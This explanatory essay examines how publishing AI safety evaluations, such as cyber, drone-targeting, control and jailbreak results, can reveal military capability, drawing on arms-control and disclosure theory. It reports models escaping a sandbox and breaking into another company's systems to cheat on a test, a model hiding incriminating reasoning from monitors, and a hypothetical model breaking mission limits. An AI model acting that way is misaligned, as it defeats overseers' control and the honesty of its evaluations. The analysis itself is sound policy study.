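# When AI safety results reveal military capability: the tradeoff between transparency and security

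## Why can an AI safety result be a military secret?

The transparency-security tradeoff is the conflict between showing enough to prove compliance or safety and showing so much that a rival gains a military advantage. The term comes from the study of arms control. A state that lets foreign inspectors count its missiles also lets them see where the missiles are. In the Belfer Center seminar talk *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Jane Vaynman, a political scientist who studies agreements between adversaries, explained that the information states need to be sure the other side is complying can also expose other capabilities or targets.

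Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same difficulty. Safety testers learn, among other things, how much harm a system could do, and armies often want systems that can do harm. The reporting state is the state that holds such a result and may disclose it. The rival is the adversary that interprets the disclosure or the lack of one.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as attack a network or help build a weapon. In a cyber evaluation, testers typically place the model in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox), give it ordinary hacking tools and a target, and record how far it gets. In biology, a model cannot handle the materials itself, so testers may compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

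The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a raw score is not enough to evaluate a model's capability. The same model may help a trained team with a laboratory a great deal and a novice hardly at all. A proper evaluation therefore specifies who is using the model and what they already have; which bottleneck the model removes; how it changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; and which obstacles remain. CSIS distinguishes this from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that behaves as intended can still be dangerous if its user means harm, while one that misbehaves may be too weak to do serious damage.

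A robustness finding describes how well a model or its safeguards hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. For example, testers might try to persuade a model to answer requests it normally refuses, and record which approaches work. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, Congressman Khanna (2026) cited a preliminary robustness finding by American and British government testers that the guardrails of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, do not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

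### Who runs them, and who publishes

Developers run these evaluations on their own models before release. They also bring in outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how often these evaluators get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Britain and the United States have their own government testers. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has a small center in the Commerce Department, known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed, and their agreements with it support testing in classified environments. Military and intelligence staff take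 part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency (NSA) among its members.

A developer and a state have different reasons to withhold safety results, even for the same model. A developer writes for customers, regulators and the public, and chooses how much detail to include. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers summaries of findings on its less mature risk categories "where feasible". The company withholds details mainly because they might help criminals or competitors. A state's testers may have used the model without safeguards, and may have tried it against networks whose design is classified. A foreign military will read their report as evidence of what that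 state's forces could use. The state can also classify the whole report, which a company has no power to do.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models cross the threshold for special handling. James Sanders, annotating the order in CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), found the classification unusual. He noted that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but routinely publish results and methods, including for cyber risks.

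Within days, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. At the end of June, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House about the reported instruction. The Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the center was still not publishing in November. The White House also withheld the voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

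There is a serious case for some of this secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the practical use of early testing is to give the government a head start, and that it would want to keep a head start in offensive cyber capability private anyway. There is also a bureaucratic explanation. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in the article that Hindustan Times carried, some officials saw the halt as a sign that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Outsiders, including foreign governments, cannot easily tell whether a government is silent because of a military secret or an internal dispute over authority.

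### Why show a rival anything

If secrecy were the only consideration, a state would never report at all. It has at least three reasons to do so.

A government may want to show that its military AI systems are under control. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

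Promises like these are easy to make and hard to check from abroad. A state whose systems do obey has an interest in proving it, because a rival that doubts it may keep its own forces on higher alert or mistake a malfunction for an attack. Civilian AI has already malfunctioned in a way that could have been mistaken for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their sandbox and, without being told to, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. If they had broken into a foreign defense ministry instead, its officials would have had to guess whether someone had ordered it.

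A state may also report to get something in return. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity" and said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices reveals much less than exchanging results, since a state can explain how it tests without disclosing what it found. But a state that wants to see the other side's results will probably have to share some of its own.

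The third reason is to support an agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared international arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the bodies that police nuclear and chemical programs. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program while a party to it until defectors exposed the program. Two states that agreed to limit what their military AI may do would need some evidence that the limits hold, and test results are the obvious candidate.

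The rival will read the report for more than the reassurance that all three reasons assume it wants. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, argued in July 2026 for renewed talks with China on AI safety. She said talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, and that a country that shuts itself out loses the chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can presumably make the same calculation about American results.

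The features that make a safety evaluation good also make it useful to an enemy. An evaluation that follows CSIS's advice identifies which barrier a model removes, for whom and by how much, and which barriers remain. A military planner would ask an intelligence service for much the same information. A robustness finding can be worse for the reporting state, because it identifies the conditions in which the system fails.

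### A result in two parts

In a hypothetical case, a state's cyber command has a model it intends to use to defend its own networks and, when ordered, to attack others. The command tests the model twice before deploying it.

The control test checks whether the model stays within its instructions. Testers give it missions in which it must work only on specified machines and stop when told to. They leave open shortcuts that would finish the job faster by breaking one of these limits, and count how often the model takes one. It does so in 3 of 1,000 trials.

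In the capability test, the model tries to break into a copy of a modern military network while human defenders guard it. The model succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts.

The state would be happy for its rival to learn the control result, because an obedient weapon is less likely to start a war by accident, and both sides gain if both know the weapon is obedient. But it would want to keep the capability result secret, because the rival could use it to estimate the danger to its own networks and would then have a reason to rebuild them.

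Publishing the control result alone would give the rival little reassurance. A model that keeps to its limits in 997 trials may be obedient, or it may be too weak to find the shortcuts. To tell which, the rival has to know whether the model was capable of taking them. The rival also has to believe that the command tested the model it will field rather than a tamer substitute, and the most direct evidence would be a performance that only the real model could manage. The state can therefore make its evidence of restraint more convincing by revealing more of the model's capability, but this also tells the rival more about the weapon. How much it has to reveal depends on the difficulty of the missions. A model needs little skill to behave well on easy ones, but that result would also do little to reassure the rival.

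The control result carries its own risk. A careful reader will ask what happened in the three bad trials, and answering honestly means describing the circumstances in which the model goes outside its orders. A rival could try to recreate those circumstances.

### Proof, cost and two bodies of theory

Two ideas from economics help to state the problem exactly. The first is verifiable disclosure, which is the disclosure of information that its holder can withhold but cannot falsify, because the reader can check it. For example, a graduate can leave a poor grade off a job application but cannot safely report a better one, because the employer can ask the university.

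A bare announcement of "3 in 1,000" does not meet this standard. The command could have set easy missions or left out the bad runs, and the rival would have no way of knowing. To make the figure verifiable, the state would have to let someone the rival trusts watch or repeat the tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for outside evaluators, which give a sense of what this might involve. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model inputs and see its outputs (black-box access), and they receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine the model's inner workings (white-box access) and receive comprehensive information. Developers often limit access even for evaluators they have invited, and a cyber command is unlikely to give a rival's scientists more.

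The second idea is proprietary cost, the loss that a disclosure causes by informing a competitor or adversary. A company that reports large profits from one product shows its competitors which product to imitate. Wasil and colleagues note that worries about proprietary information led the United States to reject a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. If the cyber command's result were disclosed, the rival might repair its networks, speed up its own program or try to copy the model. A published capability result does not give the rival the model, but it shows which model is worth copying. The US government is already concerned about copying. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American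 models, and that Beijing called the accusation groundless.

The terms "verifiable disclosure" and "proprietary cost" come from disclosure theory, a branch of economics and accounting that studies when people choose to reveal a result that others can check. The theory usually deals with sellers and company managers, and it is useful here mainly for explaining silence. Buyers who know that a seller could have shown a good result tend to take silence as a sign of a bad one. In the simplest models, this suspicion leads almost everyone to disclose, a process called unraveling. A proprietary cost can stop unraveling, so that some people with good results stay silent.

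Scholars of arms control ask what inspections two enemies who do not trust each other could both accept. Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, have argued that sometimes no such inspections exist, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. Their theory covers terms that two governments negotiate, while disclosure theory covers a choice that one party makes alone, usually in front of investors or business competitors. A state that publishes an AI safety result also chooses alone, but its reader is a military adversary, so explaining the case requires both theories.

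## What does a rival learn from a published safety result?

A published safety result usually contains several kinds of information, each useful to a rival in a different way. One is the level of a capability, such as how often the cyber command's model breaks into the network. Another is the gap between that model and others, including the rival's own. The report may also describe the conditions in which the model fails at the task, and weaknesses in the safeguards, meaning ways to get the model to do something its owner has forbidden. If the testers explain how they worked, the rival can copy their method and use it on its own systems.

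Some of the most detailed public examples come from AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested general-purpose models, not weapons, but a foreign defense ministry would look for the same kinds of information in a military report.

### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons work

On September 10, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which reports tests of two kinds of military work. The first is intelligence targeting, which means working out who and where people are from scattered information. The second is weapons development, in this case software for small drones. Anthropic compared its Claude models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview) with open-weight models from Chinese developers, mainly Kimi K3. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run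 it privately, where the developer cannot monitor its use.

There were three targeting tests. In the first, models read invented social media posts by members of two fictional protest movements and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth watching. In the second, they estimated where each of 6,000 real photographs was taken, without tools. In the third, they read a week of real posts by each of 1,697 anonymized Twitter users and estimated where the user lived, with the help of a search tool.

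In the main weapons test, models wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. Anthropic made nine versions of the test, varying the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings. Each model had five sessions of twelve launches per version and could revise its software after every launch. A model's score is the share of its 540 launches that hit the vehicle.

| Model | Simulated strikes that hit | Median error, photographs | Median error, text |
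|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 181 km | 21.7 km |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 37.0 km | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 10% | 47.2 km | 20.9 km |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 385 km | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 384 km | 31.3 km |

Anthropic listed several limits to these figures. The social media posts were artificial, so the company treats those scores as a rough guide to differences between models. It had no human scores for its own photographs, so for comparison it used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street images. The top players had a median error of 151 km. The weapons tests took place entirely in simulation, with much simpler images than a real camera would produce. Anthropic also did not measure how much the models would help an actual user, who would still need materials and equipment.

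Other limits could instead make the results understate what the models can do. In the weapons tests, the models had no internet access and no human engineer to correct their mistakes, so Anthropic considers the results "a floor rather than a ceiling".

### What a defense ministry could infer from the successes

Judging by the targeting scores, a ministry's own people seem easier to find than they used to be. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis has protected many potential targets more than secrecy has. The data needed to find them were often available, but analysts were scarce. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set of posts, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. A ministry that learned this might restrict what its soldiers post online. It might also start searching data on foreign personnel that it already holds but never had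 the staff to analyze.

The drone scores are a better guide to which model is worth having. Against a parked, clearly visible vehicle, Opus 5 hit on 80% of launches and Mythos Preview on 70%. A ministry with few weapons engineers learns that a commercial model can do part of an engineer's work, and that the best model for drones is not the best for photographs. Anthropic says it has added filters to block requests for weapons work, so the ministry could not simply buy this help, but it would know which model to try to obtain.

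A Chinese ministry would get an unusually precise account of the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models. Kimi K3 hit its target in 1.6% of launches overall, or about nine of 540. Nearly all those hits came in the easiest version of the test, against a parked, visible vehicle, where it hit 15% of the time, or nine of 60. It did better at dropping a simulated payload on a stationary target, succeeding on 83% of flights, though Opus 5 landed almost every drop. At locating people from their posts, it was only about 6 km behind the best American model. A planner could conclude that a Chinese model is already good enough at locating people, and that the money should go into drone guidance.

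The size of a gap between models can depend on the measure. On photographs, the median error of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was ten times that of Mythos Preview. But a guess that is off by hundreds of kilometers is useless to someone looking for a person, so an intelligence service would care more about how often a model gets very close. The gap is much smaller by that measure, with Mythos Preview placing 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km and Kimi K3 placing 16.7%.

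Anthropic in effect gave Kimi K3's developer a free evaluation by testing the model. Governments do this too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with others on a cyber skills benchmark. AISI has also estimated the gap in time, finding that V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was comparable on cyber tasks to an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. An American reader can treat such a figure as an estimate of how long a lead lasts, though AISI cautioned that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability.

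A small gap between two models' scores may not reflect a real difference in capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on its hardest individual tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

### What it could infer from the failures

No model in Anthropic's strike test could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. In a separate navigation test, every model did badly when the simulation gradually falsified the satellite positioning signal. A defence ministry would readily conclude that familiar countermeasures still work.

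Relying on this conclusion would be risky. Anthropic notes that camouflage is easier to achieve in its simulation than in reality, and that some real drones carry equipment that would avoid the most common failure. A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, while a failure shows only that one group of testers, with one budget and one set of tools, did not get the model to do it.

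AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a failure can go out of date. The tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results on a range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the test gave little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

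The warning proved justified in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A ministry reassured by the April failure would have had to revise its view within weeks.

AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Figures like these, unlike a success rate alone, would help a military planner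 estimate how many attempts a budget could pay for.

A rival can also learn from AISI's caveats. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, it was small and unusual in design, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Defenders can infer that a good security team may still stop these models, and attackers can infer that the next thing to test is whether the models can get past one. Neither should assume the models have reached their limit, since The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'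 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the findings a conservative estimate.

### What it could do with the method

A rival could use Anthropic's description of its drone tests to build a similar simulation, then test its own secret models on the same kinds of task. This would give it some idea of how they compare with Opus 5 without revealing anything about them. The comparison would be loose because the rebuilt simulation would differ from the original in many details.

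A rival would have learned much more if the testers had released the test itself. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared how much seven of them published. Google DeepMind had released its tests of cyber skills and of models' ability to evade oversight, so that anyone could run them. Meta had said it tested for cyber risks, but gave no numbers and few details.

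A rival can save time by copying a published test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post. If the test scores results automatically, a rival can also train on it, adjusting a model until it scores better. This could produce a more capable weapon, or only a model that is good at the test. Publishing the exact test used to judge whether a model obeys orders can also hurt the reporting state, because its own contractors may train their models to pass it. The result would then be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

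### Scores and categories

A state might try to reveal less by publishing a category, such as "high risk", instead of the scores. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra give some idea of how much this would hide.

OpenAI sorts its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

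On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. It gave no scores. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level, and added some results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the category when the company released the model two days later.

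A rival could already learn a good deal from the August statement. The rival had the definition of the category and knew that OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It could also tell how fast OpenAI was moving, since the company had released its first model treated as High, the level below Critical, only in February. Because the definition refers to real, well-protected systems, a rival could arguably learn more about military usefulness from the label alone than from a success rate on a simulated network.

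But the label does not show how far above the threshold the model is, how reliably it works, what an attack costs or where it fails. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, provides some of this detail. On tasks involving real software and hardware, Astra succeeded on 63% of those rated easy, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 30% of those rated medium, up from 15%. Models with the same label can also differ in ways it does not show. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money.

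Scores can reveal less than they seem to. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, which mostly shows that the benchmark has become too easy to measure Astra's ability. Small samples also make scores imprecise. The cyber command's model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88% for its true success rate. A rival would learn only a little less from an announcement that the model succeeds "more than half the time", which would put the rate between 50% and 100%. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones give an even wider interval, roughly 7% to 65%.

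A category with a low threshold and a broad definition protects a state best but reassures people least. Categories can also be harder to check than scores. A foreign government that doubts a company's score could try to reproduce it if it got access to the model. OpenAI based the Critical designation partly on expert judgment, which is harder to repeat.

### Tests before and after safeguards

The scores above include tests of models with and without their safeguards. AISI switched the safeguards off for its Zero Energy tests. OpenAI instead measured how well the model was restrained, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

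Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report the results of tests run both before and after adding safeguards. A pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and estimates the harm someone could do if the safeguards failed or a thief stole the model. A post-mitigation test estimates the harm someone could do with the model as the company offers it.

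Either result can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets past the refusals. If a model answers all such requests, it may still be harmless because its answers are useless, although the company then knows it needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one. When a model has dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would allow a company to offer it online with suitable restrictions but not to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it refuses unreliably, they would require stronger safeguards before any release.

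They illustrated this with four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate what each model knew. They then had some of the questions rewritten as dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Anyone who saw only the chemistry scores would have thought the two equally risky. This was a demonstration, not a safety assessment. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version, describes the thresholds used for acceptable risk as arbitrary.

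One objection the paper considers is that a company needs only a single convincing argument that its model is safe, so if the model cannot do anything dangerous, it should not matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the tests should also help people plan for later models. Another objection is that a version of the model without safeguards would be worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues accept this risk but think good security could control it.

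Their argument is convincing when the reader is a regulator, but a rival's military would use the same two results differently. It could use the result before safeguards to estimate what the reporting state's own forces could do, since a state can arrange to use a model without the refusals that a company builds in for customers. It could use the result after safeguards to estimate what the rival's agents could get out of the model by posing as ordinary customers. A large difference between the two suggests that the weights are worth stealing, so a foreign intelligence service may target a dangerous model that refuses reliably, even though a regulator may be fairly comfortable with it.

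Bowen and colleagues allowed for secrecy. Where full publication would be unsafe, they proposed that companies give detailed results to a trusted government institute, which would publish a summary, and that companies at least say publicly whether a model had crossed set thresholds. This works for citizens who trust the institute, but a rival has little reason to trust it, so the summary would do little to reassure that rival. Redaction and secure testing are attempts to provide more reassurance.

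### Should anyone publish the flaws?

Robustness findings raise a harder problem, because a detailed description of a flaw can help people exploit it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that it is unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, before the developer has fixed it, because malicious users could use it in the meantime. They also report that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

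Computer security researchers have long argued for openness. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding how a system works makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it. The secret may get out, and the people depending on it will have had a false sense of security. Openness also lets many outsiders look for flaws, so the owner hears about more of them and can repair them sooner.

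These positions are closer than they sound. Hall and colleagues describe a broad view in their field that whoever finds a flaw should disclose it in stages, usually to the owner first, and eventually to the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much the same for AI. They complain that some developers make researchers sign agreements to keep their findings secret indefinitely, even after the flaw is fixed, and that others barely respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a serious jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The prospect of publication gives such a company a reason to act.

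All of this assumes that a repair will come reasonably soon, which is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Even if they are right about jailbreaks, their argument does not cover every flaw. When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehavior. The model sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI said it was still investigating, so it published this weakness before it had a full solution, but only in general terms.

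The developer of an open-weight model can also release a safer version, but it cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The American and British finding about Kimi K3's weak guardrails therefore helps attackers choose a model as well as alerting defenders to the risk, and this will remain true for as long as people use those copies.

The case for openness was partly a response to hostile states. Hall and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communications system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. A cipher can meet this standard because its key is separate from its design. The enemy can know how the cipher works as long as the key is secret, and an army that loses a key can issue another. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of the key. If the cyber command's model exceeds its orders in certain circumstances, that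 tendency comes from its training, and the command may need months to train it out without damaging something else.

Outside scrutiny also helps a military system less. Thousands of researchers can examine a commercial model and suggest repairs, but hardly anyone outside the command can examine its model, so publishing the flaw would attract little help. The rival would be the main outside reader with the money and motive to study it.

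The openness view therefore does not justify publishing the details of a flaw that a hostile state could exploit and the owner cannot soon repair. It still supports telling more people inside the state than a secretive command might like, including the officers who will use the model and testers who do not answer to its developers. The command could publish how often its model broke its limits and keep the circumstances secret while it works on a repair. But it should plan as though the rival will discover those circumstances, because a rival that did would have every reason to hide the discovery.

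## Why should silence count as bad news, and how does a cost of disclosure stop that?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof of unraveling, in which sellers have to disclose what they know because customers are suspicious of silence. They found that if disclosure is free and customers can check it, a seller will reveal even that the product is poor.

If we apply their argument to states, a good result is one that the reporting state would like its rival to know about, such as a control test in which the model nearly always stayed within its orders. The higher the rival's estimate of the result, the better off the state is.

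### How unraveling works

Suppose a control test gives a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most reassuring and all five scores are equally likely. The state can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one. If it stays silent, the rival credits it with the average of the scores it thinks a silent state might have.

If the rival expected a state to stay silent whatever its score, it would assume a silent state had the average score, 3. A state with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. The rival knows this, so it concludes that a silent state must have a 1, 2 or 3, and lowers its estimate to 2. Now a state with a 3 does better by publishing, which leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. A state with a 2 then publishes too. Only a state with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the rival takes silence to mean a 1.

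This doesn't have to happen over time, because both sides can work through the reasoning before the state decides. A state that stays silent on the first day already gets credit for only a 1. The argument also works for a single state, even when there are no others to compare it with. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, was particularly interested in a monopolist selling a new product to customers who would never buy from him again, since such a seller has the strongest reason to mislead.

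Grossman's example is a box of apples. Customers can see that it holds at most 100, and they know the seller has counted the apples. If the seller says nothing, customers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three". If he promises at least six, there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have promised at least seven. Customers therefore credit a vague claim only with the minimum it guarantees. Similarly, if a state's model obeyed in 997 of 1,000 trials but the state announced only that the model obeyed "more than 95% of the time", others would credit it with about 95%.

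Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds several pieces of data on a product. The salesman may conceal any piece but may not misreport it, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom's proof uses the buyer's average estimate rather than going score by score. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never has to accept a lower estimate than the product deserves. A buyer who reasons correctly is also right on average. Since the buyer never underestimates a product, any overestimate would push the average too high, so every estimate must be correct. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

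Milgrom also had to rule out an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman never reports anything useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. He thought this unreasonable because a buyer who receives precise, relevant information would want to use it. This outcome is easier to imagine between hostile governments, where a ministry may dismiss whatever its rival publishes as propaganda. But if the ministry could check the report, ignoring it would mean planning its defense with worse information than it had available.

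### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling happens only if a result exists and the reader knows it exists. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples. If they thought he might not have counted them, a seller with an empty box could keep quiet and be mistaken for one who had never counted.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analyzed this case in 1985, and Smith works through the mathematics in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is a chance p that a state has no result and cannot prove that it has none. States with results below √p/(1 + √p) then stay silent. With p = 0.25, the cutoff is one third. A quarter of all states are silent because they have no result, and another quarter because their result is below a third. The rival expects an average of 0.5 from the untested states and about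 0.17 from the others, so it rates a silent state at about 0.33. A state with a lower result therefore looks better if it stays silent.

A government's freedom to stay silent depends on what its rival knows about its testing. Trump's June 2026 order gives foreign governments good reason to think that the United States has results on cyber capabilities. They may know much less about whether a particular military command tests its models for obedience.

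The reader must also be able to check what the state discloses. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The statement "Our military AI is under human control" is more like the doctor's claim. A count of violations in a specified set of missions is closer to the diamond's weight, if an outsider can repeat the missions.

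Milgrom's condition is stricter, because his buyer can also check the statement "I have reported everything I know." A state that published only the best of ten runs would not meet this condition, even if every figure in its report was correct. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. If a state had results from twenty tests and let foreign experts examine three, a skeptical ministry should expect the other seventeen to be no better than the weakest of the three.

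Grossman suggested that a warranty could serve the same purpose as disclosure when quality is too hard to check. Customers can't easily verify how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and they will suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee against breakdowns. A state could in principle promise compensation if its system attacked the wrong target, but that promise would be worth little if the mistake started a war.

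A state may not want to announce everything, even when others can check what it says. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, noted that under most theories of the time, full disclosure was the best policy whenever managers could make credible announcements. Grossman had deliberately limited his argument to disclosures that cost almost nothing to make and verify. This is the assumption that most obviously fails for a military AI result.

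### Adding a fixed cost

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 built models in which disclosure is costly. In Verrecchia's model, a manager has information about a company's value, and publishing it reduces that value by a fixed proprietary cost. As Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, investors then cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or news that is good but not good enough to justify the cost.

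As a simple example, suppose the state's result, x, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The state gains x if the rival knows the result. Publishing costs the state c, in the same units, whatever the result. If c is 0.3, the state would accept a 0.3 drop in the rival's estimate of x to keep the details secret.

Suppose the rival expects states with results below some level t to stay silent. This level is the disclosure threshold. Silent states' results would then lie evenly between 0 and t, with an average of t/2, so the rival credits a silent state with t/2. A state that publishes gets x − c. It therefore publishes if

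x − c ≥ t/2.

For the rival's expectation to be correct, a state with a result of exactly t must find both choices equally good. This means that t − c = t/2, and so

t = 2c.

| Cost (c) | Disclosure threshold (t) | States that stay silent | Rival's estimate of a silent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody discloses | 100% | 0.5 |

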